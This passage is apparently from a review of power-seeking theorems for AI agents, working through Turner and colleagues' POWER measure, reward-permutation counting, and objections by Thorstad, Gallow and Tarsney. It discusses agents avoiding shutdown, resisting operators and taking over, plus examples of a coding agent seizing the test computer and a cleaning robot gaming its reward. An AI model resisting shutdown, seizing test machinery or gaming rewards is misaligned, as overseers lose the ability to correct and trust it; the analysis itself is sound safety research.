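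### Options and POWER

Turner and colleagues start with a Markov decision process without a reward function. Following a policy from a given state produces a visit distribution, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state. As in the geometric argument about hackable rewards, these visit counts and the rewards determine the policy's return. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same return under every reward function, so the set of visit distributions available from a state fully describes the agent's options there.

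The robot at the fork now has a third room. If it goes left, it switches off permanently. If it goes right, it enters a hall and one step later settles permanently in the kitchen, the study or the bedroom. It therefore has four options. At $\gamma = 0.9$, switching off gives 1 discounted visit to the fork and 9 to the off state. Settling in the kitchen gives 1 to the fork, 0.9 to the hall and 8.1 to the kitchen.

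Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure of it in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of an optimal policy that starts in $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. If the reward of each state is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2. The hall has 3/4, because the robot can still choose the best of three rooms.

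Once the robot has settled in the kitchen, its POWER is 1/2, the same as if it were off, because POWER depends on how much choice the agent has left, and a robot that runs forever in one room has none.

An optimal policy doesn't always seek POWER either. Suppose the robot can go straight to a lobby, from which it must choose the kitchen or the study. It can also go to a porch first, and either stay there for good or continue to the lobby. The porch has a POWER of 3/4 and the lobby 2/3. But going to the porch is better only if the porch has a higher reward than both the kitchen and the study, so a far-sighted robot goes straight to the lobby with probability 2/3. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers to show that their result isn't a tautology.

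### Counting by swapping rewards

POWER depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If only the off state can earn reward under $\mathcal{D}$, it has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that would hold for most ways of assigning any given set of rewards to states.

In the theorems, one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. When the robot maximises average reward, the fork and the hall don't count, and an option is just the share of time the robot spends in each state in the long run. Going left leaves it with one option, to spend all its time in the off state. Going right leaves three, one for each room. Swapping the labels "off" and "kitchen" turns the option on the left into one of those on the right, so the options on the right contain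 a copy of the options on the left.

The same swap pairs each reward function that makes going left strictly better with one that makes the robot go right. When the off state and the kitchen exchange rewards, the kitchen gets the reward that made switching off attractive. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so within any orbit those that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right, which is the sense of "most" given earlier.

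There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the off state and the three rooms. In six of them the off state gets the 4, so the robot switches itself off. In the other 18 a room gets the 4, so the robot stays on. Swapping the off state's reward with the kitchen's in the six shutdown cases produces only six of those 18, and swapping it with the study's or the bedroom's produces the other 12. The robot therefore stays on in three quarters of the assignments, although the theorem guarantees only a half. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more swaps always mean a larger majority.

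When rewards repeat, much of the "majority" can be cases where the robot is indifferent. Suppose three of the four places are worth 1 and the last is worth 0. In one of the four possible assignments, the off state is worth 0, so the robot has to stay on to get 1. In the other three, it can get 1 whether it stays on or shuts off.

The count isn't specific to shutdown, since the robot also stays out of the kitchen in 18 of the 24 cases. The general result is that agents maximising average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could remain forever, if there are other such states. Unlike a spot in the middle of a room, shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, so an agent that tends not to end up there must tend not to go there at all.

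Turner and colleagues apply this to a position in Pac-Man where a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately if it goes left, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible end states. With a thousand alternatives, all with different rewards, only one reshuffling in 1,001 would favour dying at once. However, the model has a separate "game over" state for each final arrangement of the maze, so the alternatives include dying somewhere else later. The result supports the prediction that Pac-Man avoids dying now, which is weaker than predicting that it tries to stay alive indefinitely.

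### What the theorems assume

The theorems are about optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent. They also assume that the agent pursues its reward function, which a trained network might not do. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they don't yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

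Assuming optimality can change which choice counts as powerful. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a fork where the left branch leads to two places that are easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of those require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An all-knowing agent has more POWER on the right, but a learning agent will almost certainly never find the two hidden places, so in practice it can do more on the left.

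An agent that maximises average reward also ignores one-off losses. Suppose that to avoid shutdown the robot must pass once through a state where it loses 20 points, after which it earns one point more per step than it would in the off state. If it maximises average reward, it resists shutdown, and it would do so for any finite loss. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra points are worth at most 10 in total, so it accepts shutdown.

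Turner and colleagues have a version that holds at every discount factor, but it requires the copied options to match step by step. The fork doesn't meet this requirement, because the robot can reach the off state one step sooner than it can reach any room. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries this version needs as hard to satisfy.

### Which environments have the symmetries

In an online discussion with Turner, a critic complained that the paper gives no simple description of the environments it covers. One of the critic's counterexamples amounts to a car on a one-way street with five places to park, the last of which is a scrapyard. If the car waits at the first place, it can still reach all five and has a POWER of 5/6. Driving on leaves four places and lowers its POWER to 4/5. Yet the best place lies ahead in four cases out of five, and in those cases the optimal policy is to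 drive on despite the loss of POWER.

Turner answered that the car still ends up somewhere other than the scrapyard in four cases out of five, as the theorem predicts. He added that an agent tends to choose the action that seeks POWER when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The fork meets this condition, but the street does not, since a car that waits can still drive on later. He agreed that the paper should have explained this better.

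The critic's other example is harder to answer. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random. Dying immediately still leads to one particular end state with certainty, but every option for playing on leads to a mixture of end states, because each end state includes the ghost's position. Swapping labels can't turn a certain outcome into a mixture, so the theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet, and they leave options that are "almost similar" to future work.

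A small example shows that this is more than a gap in the proof. Suppose the player can die now, which leads to end state A, or play on, which leads to B or C with equal probability. If two of the three end states are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, dying is better in the two assignments out of three where A is worth 1, because it earns 1 while playing on earns 1/2 on average. If only one end state is worth 1, playing on is better in two assignments out of three. Neither choice has a majority in every orbit. A real game offers many more ways to play on, which may give playing on a majority in every orbit, but someone would have to show this for the game in question.

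### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad accepts the mathematics and questions what follows from it. The theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown, not agents that pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Avoiding shutdown matters if an agent is already doing something catastrophic, because people may then be unable to stop it, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to do something catastrophic. An agent that seeks POWER puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and Thorstad points out that those goals could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

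He considers whether the agent's wish to keep its options open could fill the gap, since people might use their resources to close off some of them. But getting rid of people may also close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

A reply can draw on Tarsney's argument that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one can secure its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Operators who can switch a robot off have power over its plans, and a robot that disables the switch takes some of that power away. Tarsney contrasts this with a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's.

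This reply connects avoiding shutdown with resisting operators, but resisting operators is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI agents to nation states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. How far an agent would go depends on what it would gain and what else it values, and the theorems contain no information about either.

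### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the danger would be absurdly easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. There it only carries out harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. With 97 dream states and three rooms, all with different rewards, 97% of reshufflings send the robot to Dreamland. By the same reasoning used to predict that agents avoid shutdown, most agents would choose to count sheep forever.

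Defenders of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead answer that any sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are practically the same and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he points out that defenders who give it can no longer rely on counting states. If it makes no difference whether a dull existence consists of one state or 97, the fact that shutdown is a single state can't show that agents will avoid it.

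A defender can reply by counting only the differences that matter to the agent's objective. An agent that wants paperclips finds none in Dreamland, so Dreamland counts as one outcome for it, just like shutdown. The outside world offers many different numbers of paperclips, so Dreamland would not tempt this agent, and the danger remains. But this reply requires knowing which differences matter to real objectives, whereas the theorem was supposed to work for any reward function. It is therefore a separate question whether the majority also holds among featurized rewards, which ignore most differences between states.

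### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about how a given agent will behave by reshuffling its values, since the agent acts on the values it actually has. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice, the same number as made staying switched on best for the robot. This doesn't mean that Thorstad was likely to become a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would increase the majority without making him any more dangerous.

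He thinks the same may be true of an agent that seeks shutdown. If it has some capacity to learn values, and people train it in reasonably well-chosen environments, it may never have been likely to end up with most of the reshuffled versions. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, and so show at most that designers should use some judgement.

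Turner and colleagues lend this some support by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. But the comparison with a person's upbringing assumes that training instils values about as reliably as upbringing does, which is in dispute. Suppose training gives a robot the intended goal, which includes accepting shutdown, in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case assigns the rewards of the four end states at random. Three quarters of the robots with random rewards will then stay on, or 0.75% of all the robots. The theorem supports the three-quarters figure, but the 1% failure rate and the assumption that failures are random need evidence about training. Failures might instead leave a robot's acceptance of shutdown intact, or systematically make it more likely to resist.

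Even a modest probability of power-seeking could matter if the agent is powerful enough. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. He adds that the more interesting question is whether such an agent would seek power when success is unlikely and failure would have serious consequences.

### What follows from random desires

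In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks what decision theory can then predict. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving current desires, and towards choices that leave more options for later.

The first of these arises because averaging makes extreme values less likely. Suppose a robot can choose the kitchen, the study, or a coin toss between the bedroom and the attic, and the reward of each room is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The value of the coin toss is the average of two rewards, so it is seldom very high. The coin toss is the best choice with probability 7/24, slightly less than one third. The biases can also conflict. In Pac-Man with a random ghost, playing on keeps more choices open, but dying immediately makes the outcome certain.

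Gallow concludes that most of the other items on Bostrom's list are not convergent even in this weak sense, and that an agent with random desires has no better than even odds of promoting its own survival or acquiring resources. One objection is that his models contain nothing like a resource, something that leaves an agent better placed to pursue its goals later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also challenges the list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, though Gallow accepts a bias toward preserving them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that the size of the biases Gallow identifies is an open question.

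### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the thesis without relying on Markov decision processes. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. It has a utility for each outcome and maximises expected utility. Its power at any point is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about from there. Its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that is symmetric in the sense described earlier. That distribution does not rule out any range of utility functions in advance, except that it gives probability zero to valuing every outcome equally.

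If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. Survival may have this advantage over destruction, because an agent that survives can often produce the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. In the fork example, suppose the robot can still switch itself off after going right. If it maximises average reward, none of the 24 assignments now makes going left strictly better. In 18 it must go right, and in the other six it can go either way.

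Tarsney also considers a position that expands the set of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent could do a little better whatever it wanted. A random agent chooses such a position with probability 1, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. More money, energy or computing power might have roughly this effect. But if the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not necessarily more likely.

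Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which position has more power. In an example adapted from Tarsney, there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get.

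| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants a lower chance of the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a higher chance of the one good outcome. Both kinds are compatible with a symmetric distribution of utility functions, so we can't predict from symmetry alone which position a random agent will prefer. Tarsney uses this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents unless we know more about the distribution their utility functions are drawn from.

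Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that by the standard of its own goals, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Most agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power would therefore want it, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. In a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, convergence may have very little predictive value. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will be random or nearly random, and he allows that their values might predictably make them averse to seeking power.

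## Whether the power-seeking theorems hold for simple reward functions

Turner objected to his own theorems on the grounds that designers would not choose just any reshuffling of a reward. A set of reward functions is closed under permutation if, for every function it contains, it also contains all the functions that reassign the same values among the states. The set of all reward functions is closed under permutation, but the set that designers might write is not.

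Turner addressed this problem in 2021 by replacing the count with a simplicity prior, and again in 2022 by studying rewards that depend on features.

### Permuting a short program

Turner's 2021 result shows that, wherever the theorems apply, some reasonably simple reward functions make an agent seek power, so a contrived program isn't needed. Suppose a short program $p$ computes a harmless reward function, meaning one that makes the robot at the fork switch itself off. A slightly longer program can swap the labels "off" and "kitchen" and then run $p$. The new reward function gives the kitchen the reward that the off state had before, so the robot stays on.

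Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest description of the swap and $c$ the length of the code that applies it. Every program for a harmless reward has a counterpart that is $K + c$ bits longer, so

$$P(\text{power-seeking}) \;\ge\; 2^{-(K+c)}\, P(\text{harmless}).$$

This guarantee is very weak. If $K + c$ is 20, the factor is about one in a million, so a prior that gave harmless rewards a probability of 0.999999 would satisfy it. An estimate of 20 bits is optimistic, since that is less than three characters of ordinary code. If the swap takes 30 characters, the factor is about 1 in $10^{72}$.

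Turner at first claimed that one constant would work for every environment. His proof uses a program that searches through permutations of the states until it finds a suitable one. The search code is always the same, but the program also needs a description of the environment, and the length of that description counts towards $K$. Turner conceded in a published correction that the bound gets weaker as environments get more complex. One critic estimated that even a very simple environment would need far more than 100 bits, which makes the factor smaller than 1 in $10^{30}$. Naming the two states directly can take fewer bits than searching for them, but naming any two of a trillion states still takes about 80 bits.

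Turner considers the bound very loose. It counts only power-seeking rewards that come from permuting a harmless one, so it leaves out those that can be written directly, such as a program that gives a point for being in the kitchen. He also points out that many other permutations would work. However, adding up permutations can't raise the bound above one half. As a critic of a similar argument observed, it takes about $\log_2 N$ bits to specify one of $N$ permutations. Those extra bits make each counterpart about $N$ times less probable than the reward it came from, so all $N$ counterparts together are no more probable than that reward.

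The same swap also turns rewards that favour the kitchen into harmless ones, so power-seeking rewards can't have all the probability either. Which kind has more depends on the programming language. In one possible language, every program gives one point for being off unless it starts with twenty 1s, in which case it runs as it would in an ordinary language. Harmless rewards then have a probability of more than 0.999999. If the default is instead a point for being in the kitchen, power-seeking rewards have a probability that high. Nobody would choose either language, but the theorem holds in both, so it doesn't determine which kind of reward a reasonable simplicity prior favours.

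### Swapping weights instead of states

In 2022 Turner considered rewards that are weighted sums of features. He shuffled the feature weights instead of the values assigned to states, so every resulting reward was still a weighted sum of those features.

One of his examples is a small grid where the agent maximises average reward and can stay on any square. To the left of the start are a blank square and a square with a triangle. To the right are a blank square, a circle and a star. If every square can have its own reward, the 2021 theorem guarantees that at least half of each orbit favours going right. (Counting only these five squares, the share is 3/5 when all the rewards differ.)

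Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, and a blank square earns nothing. The two blank squares are interchangeable, which leaves one shape on the left and two on the right. At least 2/3 of the ways to arrange any three weights now favour going right, up from the earlier guarantee of 1/2. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the triangle on the left gets the 3 in only two of the six arrangements. If all three weights are negative, the agent does best on a blank square, which it can reach in either direction.

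The method works here because the features respect the symmetry of the grid. Swapping the triangle's square with the circle's and then reading off the shape gives the same result as reading off the shape and then swapping "triangle" with "circle". Turner proves that when this condition holds, a symmetry of the states carries over to the features.

Other features give different results in similar grids. Suppose the reward is $\alpha_1 x + \alpha_2 y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the agent's coordinates. In one grid, going up leads only to the point (0, 1), while going right makes (1, 0) available. If going up is strictly better, swapping the two weights makes going right strictly better, so going right is at least as good as going up for at least half of each orbit.

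In another grid, the agent can reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) by going left, or (1, 0) and (1, 1) by going right. No relabelling of $x$ and $y$ turns the points on the left into points on the right, even though the two sides look like mirror images. The table gives the highest reward on each side for four choices of weights.

| Weights on $x$ and $y$ | Best on the left | Best on the right | Agent goes |
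|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −1 | 2 | Right |
| −1, −1 | 2 | −1 | Left |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Left |

Swapping equal weights changes nothing, so the agent goes right for every member of the orbit of (1, 1) and left for every member of the orbit of (−1, −1). Predicting the agent's choice requires knowing which signs the designers are likely to use.

Defining rewards over features can also weaken the tendency to favour survival. Suppose a reward has one weight for being alive and another for being dead. Swapping the weights reverses the preference, so as many weight assignments favour death as survival, even in an environment where rewards over individual states would favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more. At the fork, the three rooms would count as a single outcome, like the dream states in the reply to Thorstad, and the share of assignments that keep the robot on would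 fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

A reward function with very few features has few permutations. One with four different weights has 24 permutations in its orbit, but one with a single weight, such as a point per unit of dirt collected, has only itself. A claim about "most of its orbit" is then a claim about that one reward function, and the only way to find out whether it favours power is to work out what an agent maximising it would do.

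### Resources in StarCraft and Minecraft

Turner does this for two games. One is StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. He imagines training an agent against an opponent with a fixed policy, where the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game.

If all the weights are zero, training has no effect, and a randomly initialised network soon loses. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw away its resources and collect no more, after which winning or losing doesn't affect its reward. If at least one weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much as it can of a resource with a positive weight, so it must survive. Turner concludes that power-seeking occurs whenever at least one weight is positive. Since this holds for every such reward, he doesn't need to check whether a reward's reshufflings are plausible.

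His second case is Minecraft, a game of mining and building. The reward is a weighted sum of the iron ore and coal in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days. With only negative weights, the agent does not hoard ore or coal in chests, but otherwise gets little feedback to learn from. With a positive weight and a good enough learning algorithm, the agent tends to stay alive.

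Turner trained no agents to test these predictions, and he says that one could have reached them without the theory. Tarsney lists resources among the things that increase an agent's power, so a reward that counts resources is a direct reward for a form of power.

Commenters objected to the claim about negative weights. If a player starts with a large stockpile and has to get rid of it, an opponent can interfere, so the player may do better to cripple the opponent first. Even without an opponent, the player might build more factories to spend the stockpile faster. One commenter compared this to chess variants in which players try to lose. Early moves in these variants look much like ordinary chess, because forcing an opponent to do anything, even win, requires a dominant position.

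Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent and the standard game, where players start with few resources and can spend them on a unit or two. He agreed that other games could give an agent with negative weights a reason to seek power, and said he had not meant the example as a general rule. One can therefore infer little about power-seeking from the sign of a weight without also knowing how hard it is for the agent to get what the weight rewards.

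### When a permuted reward is still plausible

Turner states a general condition that covers featurized rewards and any other restricted set. Let $D$ be the set of rewards that designers might plausibly use, let $A$ be a set of outcomes with few options, and let $B$ be a larger set that contains $n$ copies of $A$, each of which has its own permutation $\phi_i$. The tendency towards $B$ holds within $D$ if

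$$R \in D \text{ and } R \text{ favours } A \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \phi_i \cdot R \in D \;\text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, n,$$

where $\phi_i \cdot R$ is the permuted reward. In other words, permuting a plausible reward that favours $A$ must give another plausible reward.

This condition is much weaker than full closure. A plausible reward that favours $B$ needs no counterpart, so adding such rewards to $D$ can't break the condition. If $D$ contains no rewards that favour $A$, the condition holds automatically, as with the positive weights in StarCraft. But a single plausible reward that favours $A$ and has no plausible counterpart breaks it.

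Turner believes that the ways designers specify objectives are expressive enough for the condition to hold in the appropriate situations. This is easy to accept for some features, since a designer who might reward iron twice as much as coal might also do the reverse. The claim is less believable when designers know which outcomes are good. Swapping the weights for success and collision in the driving reward for crossing an intersection would reward the car for crashing and punish it for getting across, which no designer would do on purpose.

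Unit tests raise a different difficulty, because the same reward function can favor taking power or not, depending on whether the agent can earn the reward without it. Suppose a coding agent can either work honestly or first take control of the computer that runs the tests, and its reward depends only on whether the code passes. If the agent can solve the problem honestly, it can pass or fail by either route, so neither is better, whatever weight the reward function gives to passing (ignoring costs and the risk of failure). Taking control makes many more outcomes possible, but they all give one of the same two rewards. If the agent can't solve the problem, honest work always fails, so taking control is strictly better whenever passing has positive weight.

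### Utilities that depend on the agent's actions

Restricting the set of rewards can also create a new tendency. Suppose a robot first chooses to switch off or stay on, and then sends signal 1 or signal 2 to its motors. If it is off, its camera shows a blank image whichever signal it sends. If it is on, signal 1 takes it to the kitchen and signal 2 to the study.

A utility function over action-observation histories can give each complete record of what the robot did and saw its own value. There are four such records, two in which the robot is off and two in which it is on. Of the 24 ways to assign them four different values, 12 favour switching off and 12 favour staying on. If the utility can depend only on what the robot sees, the two records in which it is off must have the same value, because the image is blank in both. That leaves three distinct observation histories, and four of the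 six ways to assign them different values favour staying on.

Turner works out a larger example in which the agent flips one pixel of an image at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect the image. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, surviving makes $10^{196}$ different histories of observations possible, while dying leads to only one. At least $10^{196}$ out of every $10^{196} + 1$ reshufflings of a utility function over observations therefore make surviving at least as good as dying. If the utility function can also depend on actions, the dead agent's ineffective moves count too, so dying also allows $10^{196}$ histories and the two choices are exactly balanced. A random utility function of this kind assigns some of its highest values to meaningless sequences of movements, so optimal behaviour looks like random twitching.

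Rewards that depend only on the final state fall in between. For an image of four pixels, Turner counts 16 final images for a surviving agent and one for a dead agent, so at least 16/17 of the reward functions in each orbit favour survival. The correct share is 8/9, because every step flips exactly one pixel and so only half of the 16 images can occur at the end. If the reward depends on the full history of observations instead, the odds in the same example exceed $10^{29}$ to 1.

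This doesn't mean that designers can prevent power-seeking by letting the utility function depend on actions, a possibility one commenter raised. Many utility functions over actions and observations ignore the actions, and an agent with one of these behaves exactly as before. The two choices are balanced only across the whole set, because it also contains utility functions that value ineffective movements. Permuting a utility function that ignores actions can produce one that depends on them, so the set of functions that ignore actions lacks the counterparts that kept the choices balanced.

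This matters for language models because their actions are the text they write. A reward that could assign any value to any text would depend on actions in this way, and counting reward functions would not by itself give a reason to expect power-seeking. Whether a tendency appears depends on which differences between texts do not affect the reward, and when the reward is for matching a reference answer, nearly all of them do not.

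### Agents that do not optimise

The arguments so far all concern optimal behaviour. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli do not assume optimality and consider any procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function or a list of weights, and produces a decision. The procedure can be an entire training run. In that case, the result is about how trained behaviour varies with the reward, and the trained agent need not have reward as its goal.

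Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure leads to an outcome in $A$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(A \mid \phi \cdot \theta) < f(B \mid \phi \cdot \theta).$$

At least as many members of each orbit then favour $B$ as favour $A$. If $n$ permutations do this, the permuted parameters are all allowed, and no two permutations give the same result, then at least $n$ times as many members favour $B$ as favour $A$. At the fork, the off state's reward can be swapped with that of any of three rooms, so the theorem guarantees the three-to-one majority that the 2021 version did not prove.

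Turner and Tadepalli show how little the result assumes about rationality by using a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. They assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six possible ways. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under each of five decision procedures.

| Procedure | Death worth 0 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
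| Choose the highest value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose with probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$ | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Choose at random among values of at least 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each column covers two of the six assignments. The first three procedures favour survival in four assignments. The fourth favours it in two and is indifferent in the other four, which still meets the theorem's condition. The paper's caption wrongly says that this procedure also strictly favours survival in two thirds of cases. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

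The last row is a reason to read the title cautiously. An agent that picks outcomes at random "tends to seek power" in this sense only because two of the three outcomes are fruit. The result is general because it counts outcomes and requires hardly any competence or purpose from the agent.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player has five possible first moves, one of which is to go down a ladder. If rewards attach to moves, an agent that picks the most rewarding move chooses something other than down in four fifths of the assignments. A similar result holds for an algorithm that learns the rewards by trying moves. But if rewards attach to later outcomes, and the player dies unless it goes down, most reward functions favour going down. The two ways of assigning rewards therefore give opposite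 predictions about the same choice. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also as less useful to people who want an agent to achieve something.

They then consider whether the agent leaves the first room. If the agent can bring about any screen reachable after 1,000 steps, and each screen can have its own reward, most reward functions make it leave, because vastly more of those screens are outside the room than inside. A more realistic reward function has four weights, one for each kind of item in the player's inventory: keys, swords, torches and amulets. The deep Q-network algorithm from 2015 doesn't leave the first room with any such reward function, so changing the weights can't retarget it to the rest of the temple.

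A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. An agent that stays in the first room can end with nothing or with a key, and one that leaves can also end with a sword or with both. Turner and Tadepalli assume that all the weights are positive and different. Under any such weights, a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone, so an agent that finds the best outcome always leaves. Turner and Tadepalli argue that an agent that stays must value the key more than the sword, so swapping those two weights would make it leave. The swap affects only a learner that settles for one item.

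From such cases they conjecture that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can learn many different tasks. They expect Go-Explore, which did solve the game, to be far more retargetable than the deep Q-network, and they predict that sufficiently advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward. The conjecture is reasonable, since an algorithm can't be directed to an outcome it never finds. But an algorithm that responds well to changes in the reward also gives designers more control over the outcome. If they give one point for staying at the start, a good algorithm learns to stay there, and if they move the point to the end of the game, it learns to finish the game. The prediction is also about most settings of the reward, including a great many that no designer would choose.

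There is some experimental evidence that agents with random goals and foresight favour having more options. In a computer chess experiment, programs assigned random values to positions, and those that searched more moves ahead consistently beat those that searched fewer. A branch with more possible continuations is more likely to contain an extreme random value, so searching deeper led the programs to positions where they had more legal moves, which are usually good in chess. These programs were far from optimal, so the tendency doesn't depend on perfect play. But the values they assigned were random, unlike practical rewards.

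### From plausible rewards to probable ones

Even when every harmless reward has plausible power-seeking counterparts, they may be much less likely. Suppose each harmless reward has $n$ counterparts, no two harmless rewards share one, and each counterpart is at least $r$ times as probable as the harmless reward it comes from. Then

$$P(\text{power-seeking}) \;\ge\; n\,r\,P(\text{harmless}).$$

The fork with all 24 assignments equally likely has $n = 3$ and $r = 1$, which gives a probability of at least 3/4. Turner's bound for simplicity priors has $n = 1$ and $r = 2^{-(K+c)}$. A large $n$ can't make up for an $r$ much smaller than $1/n$. If dying in Pac-Man has a thousand alternatives, but designers are a million times more likely to write the reward that favours dying than the reward that favours any one alternative, the bound guarantees the alternatives together only a thousandth of the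 probability of the reward that favours dying.

The value of $r$ depends on what designers want and on the mistakes they make, and their usual mistakes are not permutations. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited had missing terms, badly scaled weights and hints about how to drive. A designer is much more likely to forget a term than to swap the values of two states by accident. Forgetting a term sets its weight to zero, which generally produces a reward outside the original orbit. The size of a majority within the orbit is therefore weak evidence of what such errors lead to.

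One can study these errors directly with the cleaning robot. Suppose it earns one point per unit of dirt it collects and $w$ points for each step it stays off after someone presses the switch, and that it can avoid being switched off. The designers set $w$ to 0.1 because they expect the floor to stay clean, so that a robot that stays on will soon earn nothing. But a robot that alternates between dumping dirt and collecting it earns 0.5 points per step. If it maximises its average reward, it will avoid the switch unless $w$ is at least 0.5.

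## Whether simple objectives imply goal-directed behaviour

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies even to an agent that picks outcomes at random, so it gives no reason to think that advanced AI systems will pursue outcomes at all. Coherence arguments are the best-known attempt to give such a reason. They start from the idea that an agent that avoids needless losses must act as if it were maximising something.

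### From avoidable losses to a dangerous maximiser

Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, a cherry for a banana, and a banana for an apple. Anyone who offers it all three swaps gains three cents, and the agent ends up with the apple it started with. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, which means that some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none.

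An agent that maximises expected utility can't fall into this trap. It assigns a number $u(o)$ to each outcome $o$ and chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

If a cherry has a higher number than an apple, and a banana has a higher number than a cherry, then an apple can't have a higher number than a banana.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between lotteries fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those in the fruit example. Independence requires the agent's ranking of two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of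 it outweighs everything else.

The argument about AI also includes the premise that a superintelligent agent could spot and correct any exploitable inconsistency that people could spot in it. People should therefore expect such an agent to look like a maximiser of expected utility. Since a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function may be very dangerous, advanced AI would be dangerous by default.

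### The twitching robot

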